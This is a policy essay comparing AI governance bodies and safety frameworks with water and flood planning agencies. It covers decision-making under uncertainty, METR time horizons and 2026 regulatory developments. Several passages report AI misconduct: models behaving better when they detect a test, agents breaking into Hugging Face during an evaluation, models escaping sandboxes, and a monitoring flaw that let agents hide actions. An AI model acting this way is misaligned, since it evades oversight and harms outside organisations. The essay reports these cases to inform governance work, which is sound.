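Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the standard procedure for such choices. The decision maker lists the possible actions and "states of nature", then discards any action that does no better than another in any state and worse in at least one. This step eliminates neither rule here, because the strict rule does better under compliance and the light rule does better under evasion. Using minimax regret, the decision maker then chooses the strict rule, because its largest regret is 1.5, compared with 2 for the light rule.

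The calculation assumes that whether developers comply or evade does not depend on which rule they face. If they evade only strict rules, the strict rule leads to a loss of 5.5 and the light one to a loss of 3, so the regulator should choose the light rule. The losses in the table are still correct, but it was a mistake to compare the two rules within each column, because the choice of rule also determines which column applies.

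Adding probabilities does not help unless the regulator estimates the right ones. If developers are equally likely to evade either rule, the strict rule has the lower expected loss as long as that probability is below about 57 percent. If the probabilities differ, the condition is:

1 + 4.5 × P(evade strict) < 3 + P(evade light)

If nobody would evade the light rule, the limit falls to about 44 percent. A regulator told only that developers have a 50 percent chance of evading "regulation" therefore can't tell which rule to choose.

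### Putting the response inside the future

Defenders of deep-uncertainty planning can reply, with good reason, that an analyst can define each future by how developers would respond to every rule on the list, instead of by what they do. With two rules and two possible responses to each, there are four such futures.

| Developers' response | Loss, strict | Loss, light | Regret, strict | Regret, light |
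| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comply with either rule | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Evade either rule | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Evade only the strict rule | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Evade only the light rule | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Minimax regret again selects the strict rule, whose maximum regret is 2.5 against 3 for the light rule. But if the analyst leaves out the last row as implausible, the light rule wins by 2 to 2.5. That row could be realistic, because developers might well comply with a strict rule backed by office inspections and ignore a light one that relies on their word. The dispute is now about enforcement, which the regulator can investigate and partly control. If developers would comply with a light rule but evade a strict one unless inspected, the regulator should pay for inspections as long as they cost less than 2 units.

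So the method still works, but it needs much more information. If a developer can respond to each of five rules with one of three kinds of behaviour, it has 3⁵, or 243, possible sets of responses, and two developers have 59,049 combinations. Analysts can rule out most of these, but only by making assumptions about motives. They also have to think of the behaviours themselves, because no calculation will reveal one they left out, such as a developer moving its laboratory abroad. Dominitz and Manski stress that the decision maker must specify the possible states in advance, so the theory covers "known unknowns".

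*Rebooting AI Governance*, an online proposal from 2023, recommends an agent-based model, a simulation in which governments, companies, civil society groups and users each follow their own rules and affect one another. Analysts would then search tens of thousands of simulated futures for policies that hold up. The proposal includes what it calls very rough sketches of two uses, fairness between demographic groups and existential risk. Neither sketch resolves how to find evidence for the rules that the simulated companies and governments follow, which is the hardest part.

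Some evidence could come from games. Girven reports that his team ran 52 two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", each based on one of nine crisis scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, and they spent more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 or 14 people per session. Games like these can reveal responses that no analyst had listed. But each scenario was played only about six times on average, too few to estimate how often a response would occur, and players don't bear the losses their decisions would cause, such as lost revenue from a shutdown.

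A more direct way is to ask the companies and agencies. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry of responses to set scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. A planner could put those filings into the rows of a table like the one above. To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Without such a penalty, the filings would mostly show what companies want regulators to believe.

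The filings might also need to reduce the uncertainty before anyone could model it. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how large the fund had to be, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to hold back. Uncertainty about where the danger lies can similarly make companies less likely to prepare for it, whereas uncertainty about next winter's snow has no effect on how much falls.

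Specialists in these methods have already argued for using them against human opponents. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, recommends robustness analysis for US foreign and defence policy, where planners face rivals with widely varying aims and strategies. He also warns that as modellers add detail to improve predictions, fewer people can understand or criticise the models, and assumptions once stated openly become harder to see. An agent-based model of the AI industry would face the same risk, because much of it would be assumptions about what companies want.

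### Planning cycles and doubling times

AI also changes faster than most plans do. The Environment Agency updates its Thames plan every ten years, and Louisiana renews its coastal plan every six. The Colorado has the shortest cycle of the three, with new reservoir rules about every two years.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent. Task length is counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates that the 80 percent horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow about 50-fold during one two-year cycle on the Colorado. It would grow about 20,000-fold in five years, which is mainly a reason not to extrapolate that far.

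The Thames method shows how such growth affects a decision date. The table uses it for a hypothetical legislature that wants a rule in force before AI models can do a month of skilled work, about 160 hours, and needs two years to pass and apply the rule. It counts back from 160 hours to the horizon at which the legislature would have to start. The seven-month doubling time is roughly the average since 2019 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

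| Lead time | Start at, if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Start at, if it doubles every 4.2 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 15 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 year | 49 hours | 22 hours |

In spring 2026, METR estimated that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete tasks that take people 16 hours or more, with a 50 percent success rate. By that measure, a legislature that needs two years to act should already have started, at either speed.

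This does not make planning pointless, because danger doesn't rise in proportion to the task horizon and a good rule need not change with every doubling. But it favours measures that officials can prepare in advance and use quickly, such as a power to halt a model's release, which a regulator would need to have before the warning arrived.

Progress might also slow down. *Baseline and trajectory of AI*, from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, points out that nobody knows how far AI has moved along the usual S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. It concludes that this makes prediction impossible and scenario planning very difficult. If prediction is impossible, that is a reason to use deep-uncertainty methods, with some futures in which the doubling continues and others in which it stops next year. Planning is still difficult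 when a rule has to switch from one course to another, because somebody must recognise in time which future has arrived.

### Gauges that wear out and tests that models notice

Recognising it depends on the indicators, and METR's best-known one has reached the limit of what it can reliably measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Three of the four starting points in the table above are near, at or beyond that limit. In June, METR also described its figures for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust.

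River gauges are imperfect too, but hydrologists can keep using the same ones as the river drops. AI testers have to keep writing harder tasks as models improve, and each new set of tasks makes comparisons with earlier results less certain.

A worse problem is that a model may detect the test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions, when they recognised a test than when they did not. A regulator who relied on such a test would therefore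 underestimate how often the model acts covertly in ordinary use.

Both studies used models from 2025, which are weaker than today's, but an incident from July 2026 suggests that the problem persists. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which published its investigation in August, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

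Testers can make tests more like ordinary use, or monitor models after release. They can also treat the error as uncertain and simulate futures in which the true danger is two or five times what the test shows. That protects a rule against a moderate bias, but the analyst still has to choose how large a bias to consider.

Mengesha argues that companies resist written triggers because vagueness gives them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. A trigger set too low produces false alarms, which create pressure to relax the standard, while one set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Keeping an indicator accurate also takes steady funding and staff, and Mengesha warns that without them it decays into an occasional check that gives no early warning.

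### What people have tried so far

One RAND report, *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma 2025), applies robust decision making to AI policy with a working simulation. It examines how governments could encourage or discourage automation to raise growth and limit inequality. The model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks that people now do, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. Sytsma simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of scenarios that differ in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how strongly tasks depend on one another.

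Every top-performing package included strong incentives for vertical automation, whichever goal Sytsma set. Whether a government should also encourage horizontal automation depended on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help. Very high growth was possible only under increasingly specific conditions, even for a government willing to accept more inequality. Sytsma suggests strongly favouring vertical automation and moderately restraining horizontal automation.

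This finding identifies which conditions matter, as scenario discovery is meant to do. But the uncertain quantities Sytsma names describe technology and production. They do not include China's reaction to an American incentive, even though competition with China is part of the motive for the study. A government would also have trouble applying the result. Officials cannot easily reward one kind of automation and restrain the other until they can tell the two apart in firms and industries, and Sytsma calls for new measures to do that. The study covers growth and inequality, so it gives no guidance on dangerous models.

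*AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, used experts' judgements instead of simulation. Evaluators scored more than 40 policy options for Europe against five futures: a plateau in AI progress, domination by a few companies, an arms race between the United States and China, international diplomacy, and a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own development. CFG kept 20 options, including a unified European capital market, better pay for government AI experts and research on AI safety.

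Half of the 20 options are not specific to AI. Robust options may tend to be general when the futures differ so much, since cheaper capital and expert officials are useful in nearly all of them. CFG preferred options that were robust and politically feasible to those that suit only some scenarios, so the exercise leaves aside some of the harder choices. It includes strategic uncertainty, since two of the five futures, the arms race and diplomacy, consist largely of other governments' decisions. But the evaluators took each future as given, even though CFG observes that today's policies help determine which futures are possible.

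The scoring has another weakness, which it shares with Louisiana's planning tool. The evaluators judged the options one at a time, but CFG argues that they form a system and that leaving parts out undermines the whole. A European research centre modelled on CERN, for example, would need the computing sites that another option provides. If only half the list is politically possible, the scores do not show whether that half would still be robust.

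Other groups have used scenarios without a formal test of robustness. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) work out how combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital would affect US federal debt. They conclude that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a meeting in July 2026 at which 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations looked for steps worth taking in either of two futures. Taxation and public procurement were among the areas with clearer support. Such a meeting can show which steps people from different camps will accept, but not when those steps would fail.

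The rest are proposals, including Mengesha's registry and the agent-based model in *Rebooting AI Governance*. Another is *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, in which Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its long-term options open, whatever course AI takes. The Thames planners had a similar aim, but they could name the options and the land each one needed.

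None of this work reports an official decision that relied on it. Policymakers played in Girven's games, and GovAI's *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* presented three scenarios to lawmakers as testimony and advised them to design reforms that work across all three. Governments may have used such analyses privately, but there is no public case yet in which an AI rule changed because a simulation showed where it would fail.

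## Which AI governance bodies resemble the water and flood agencies

The Environment Agency operates the Thames Barrier, measures the rising water, repairs the gates and plans their replacement. No single body does all the equivalent work for AI. Developers build the models and can stop work on them, government institutes test them, and the European Commission can order changes to models already on the market. The table compares these bodies against the conditions that helped water and flood plans lead to action.

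| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US testing centre | California and New York | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control over what gets built | Only once a model is on the market | None | None | None | Full, over their own models |
| Duty to renew the plan | Periodic review of the AI Act | None in law | None in law | Yearly reviews | Mostly self-imposed |
| Money | Commission budget | About $80 million a year | About $10 million a year | State budgets | Revenue and investors |
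| Staff | About 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety | Over 100 technical staff | Few, with no permanent head | Spread over state agencies | The most experts |
| Authority to impose losses | Fines and recalls, so far unused | None | None | Civil penalties | Only on themselves |
| Protection against a change of government | EU law | Weak | Weak | State law, which Congress could override | Managers can rewrite the rules |

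The table leaves out slow indicators and an accepted simulation model, because no AI body has them. It also leaves out appraisal rules, which matter mainly to agencies that pay for construction.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 24, 2024, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates its enforcement powers from August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said in September that the office could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according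 to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

With these powers, the office resembles the US Army Corps of Engineers more than the Environment Agency, because the Corps could stop the Mid-Barataria diversion by suspending its permit. But the Corps had to approve the diversion before anyone dug the channel, whereas a developer needs no European permit to train a model. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test broke into other organisations' systems. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argues that the Act does apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. A court may have to settle the question.

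Those incidents also led to what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the first test of the new powers. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluations and model monitoring, and on November 6 it sent both further questions. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, acknowledged that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She could open a formal investigation but had not announced one. Three months is too short to call the powers a failure, but the office cannot act on a threshold if it learns from the press that a model has crossed it.

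Staffing may become a problem too. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 employees, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 work on safety. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be at least four times the 40 safety staff, if both figures cover the same work. The Commission has begun to hire, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

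The Act requires the Commission to review the law periodically, but does not require anyone to test the rules against several possible courses of AI progress. Such testing is the part of the Louisiana and Thames planners' work that a regulator could most easily copy.

### Institutes that measure but cannot decide

The British and American AI institutes resemble the hydrologists who measure the Colorado at Lees Ferry. Everyone needs the hydrologists' readings, but other people decide how much water to release.

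The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers could close it or change its task without a vote in Parliament. It lists more than 100 technical staff, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings can reach the top of government quickly. But the institute depends on developers to let it test their models, and it cannot delay a release.

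The American centre is much weaker. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration, which now calls AI "super intelligence", renamed it. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and U.S. House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts its share of NIST's $1.85 billion in funding at $10 million. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes this as about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The American centre lost one director within days of his arrival in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

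The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so officials elsewhere cannot tie decisions to its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, and critics fear political appointees could tone down the findings. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

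A larger budget has some support. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Bill text from the Office of Rep. Lieu opens with a section on the centre. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would restore publication only if Congress included a duty to publish.

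### What the state laws enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The rules for large developers apply to companies with yearly revenue over $500 million, so the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a company's yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and report on them yearly.

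Neither state decides how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop. Under SB 53, each developer sets and publishes its own threshold, but the state can now punish a developer that ignores it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the act will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Safety frameworks as decision points

A developer's safety framework has the same parts as a decision point on the Thames. It names a capability to test for, a level at which the existing safeguards stop being adequate, and the stronger safeguards that must replace them. But a developer may earn a great deal by releasing a model that has crossed that level, and the Environment Agency has no similar financial incentive to let the water rise past a threshold.

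In its framework, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is defensible, because if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the public may end up in more danger. But if every company adopted Anthropic's condition, it could make at most one of them pause, since only one can have a significant lead at any time. In a close race, when competition is strongest, it would make none of them pause.

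California's SB 53 could not have prevented the pledge from being removed. The law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the state can penalise a company for breaking a pledge but not for removing it through this process.

The Environment Agency also revises its dates, but its 2023 update made its own job harder, whereas Anthropic's revision relaxed a limit on Anthropic. The revision may still have been right, but outsiders have good reason to ask for stronger evidence when the people who change a limit benefit from the change.

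OpenAI kept its threshold for halting development, and one of its models later crossed it. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. The chief executive or his appointee makes the final decision. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) with later press reports.

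| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation |
| August 7 | OpenAI warns that it cannot rule out the Critical cyber level for GPT-6 Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
| September 1 | OpenAI places Astra at the Critical cyber level |
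| September 3 | OpenAI begins to release Astra |
| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training again after a research model reaches the internet |
| October 1 | Training resumes |
| October 23 | OpenAI announces that training has resumed |

The designation had some effect. OpenAI publicly put its flagship model in the worst category and reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. A release with stronger safeguards does not necessarily breach the framework, since crossing a threshold on the Thames also leads to a new measure rather than a general halt.

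Still, the release began two days after the designation, so the threshold affected the terms of the release much more than its timing. OpenAI ran the process that placed the model at the Critical level, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. An independent body could have checked at least that last decision. It would have had to work quickly, because only 25 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the designation, whereas the Environment Agency allows 30 years between choosing a barrier and needing it.

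### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's two pauses are the best evidence that a developer can stop. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI first paused after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that the company moved resources to safety work. A regulator would have struggled to act as fast.

But each pause was a response to a containment failure, and a decision point should lead to action before the failure. The August pause also didn't fix the underlying weakness. A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

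The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved monitoring before it resumed. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that takes more effort.

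Outsiders could do little to check the work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Training resumed 22 days before the public learned of it.

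OpenAI made a serious effort and deserves credit for looking for flaws that it then had to disclose. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But it decided when to stop, what to repair and when to restart, under conditions it set during the emergency. No public rule would have stopped its managers from resuming after two days if they had thought a rival was about to overtake the company.

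### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

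In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The later accord moves more of the checking to the companies.

The accord had no dates in September. The companies accepted some at a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Outsiders can now at least tell whether a company is late. The accord still has no capability threshold and no consequence for missing a deadline. Companies can also limit an evaluator's access or drop the evaluator altogether, according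 to the Associated Press.

The accord is voluntary, like the workgroups that followed the 2012 Colorado study. But unlike California's river board, the companies have promised only what they control themselves.

Binding rules may follow from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on October 4. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by February 1, 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force's head, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory incident reports. One reason is that an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), but it had not yet designed the process for doing so. The practices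 that NIST and two security agencies published the same month are voluntary.

Federal officials can also use older laws. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Such a case could punish a developer for misleading the public about its safeguards, but probably only long afterward.

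### Which body comes closest

The case for the AI Office is that its authority does not depend on the companies' consent. A developer can quickly rewrite its own framework, but neither the developer nor a new government in a single member state can rewrite the AI Act. The Mid-Barataria diversion had no similar protection from a new state government.

But the office has very little control over what gets built. If it recalled a model, the developer could keep training the successor in California, and the recall would not protect people outside Europe. The office has also never used its strongest powers, so nobody knows whether the Commission would accept the political consequences of taking a popular product away from European businesses.

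AI developers resemble the water and flood agencies more closely in nearly every practical respect. They have the money, the staff and the test results, and they can stop their own work. In these respects they are like southern California's Metropolitan Water District, whose customers never saw its analysis.

AI developers might be better compared to the owners of London's riverside walls. An owner pays to raise a wall that mostly benefits the people living behind it, so owners tend to spend too little. An AI developer likewise bears all the losses from a delay, while other people bear much of the harm if a model escapes. But no AI agency can take over a developer's neglected safeguards the way the Environment Agency can take over a neglected wall.

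I therefore think the AI Office is the closest match, because it has legal authority, which is harder to add than the information and staff it lacks. Planners would still need the developers to make decision points work, since only developers can read the indicators early and stop a training run within hours.

### Two countries and seven states

The comparison with the Thames does not hold at all between countries, because the United States and China have no common authority over their developers and each gains if the other slows down first. Their position resembles that of the seven Colorado River states, where each side can wait for the other to make the larger sacrifice.

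On September 25 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council calls it an "AI" dialogue, according to the official wording reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

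The channel could be useful. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, the US government would need a fast way to show that it had not ordered an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks who will staff the channel on each side and whether the text defines an incident. The parties on the Colorado River at least share a definition of the unit they measure water in, the acre-foot.

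Trump and Xi Jinping met again in China in November. The US Treasury secretary said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the point, so neither country could hold the other to an exact wording.

In some ways the United States and China have a harder task than the seven Colorado River states. The states share a compact, a trusted river gauge, a federal government that can impose cuts on three of them, and a Supreme Court that can rule on all seven. The two countries have no equivalent. But the states are dividing a fixed amount of water, so one can gain only if another loses, while both countries gain from preventing an accident. They may therefore agree on incident reports and testing methods long before they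 agree on any limit to what their companies build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What a legislature could supply

Congress or the British Parliament could create several of the missing conditions with an ordinary law. The law could give the country's testing institute a legal basis, a multi-year budget and a duty to publish. It could require developers to report incidents and open their models to testing, and require an agency to revise the rules on a fixed schedule. It could also solve part of the problem behind Anthropic's pledge, because a rule that binds every domestic developer doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage at home.

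Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that shows what a legal trigger might look like. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The risk would have to be that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

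This draft bill has a threshold, a responsible agency and a consequence, which the White House accord lacks. But the threshold is so high that an incident like the one at Hugging Face might not meet it, even though that incident was a clear warning. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, so a weak federal regime could replace California's working one. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it is proposing, which is a reason to read the details closely.

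Passing a strong law will be difficult. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who favours one, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for a bill, it would still need four more senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks that narrower measures, such as incident reports to Congress and protection for whistleblowers, might attract majorities that large.

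Other conditions are beyond any legislature's control. No law can make AI progress as slow as sea-level rise, or make a test reliable when an AI model can detect that it is being tested. Legislators can fund better measurements, but they cannot order developers and critics to accept the same model of the danger. They have no authority over laboratories abroad. They also cannot stop a later legislature from repealing the law, although a programme with many beneficiaries, like Louisiana's, is harder to end.
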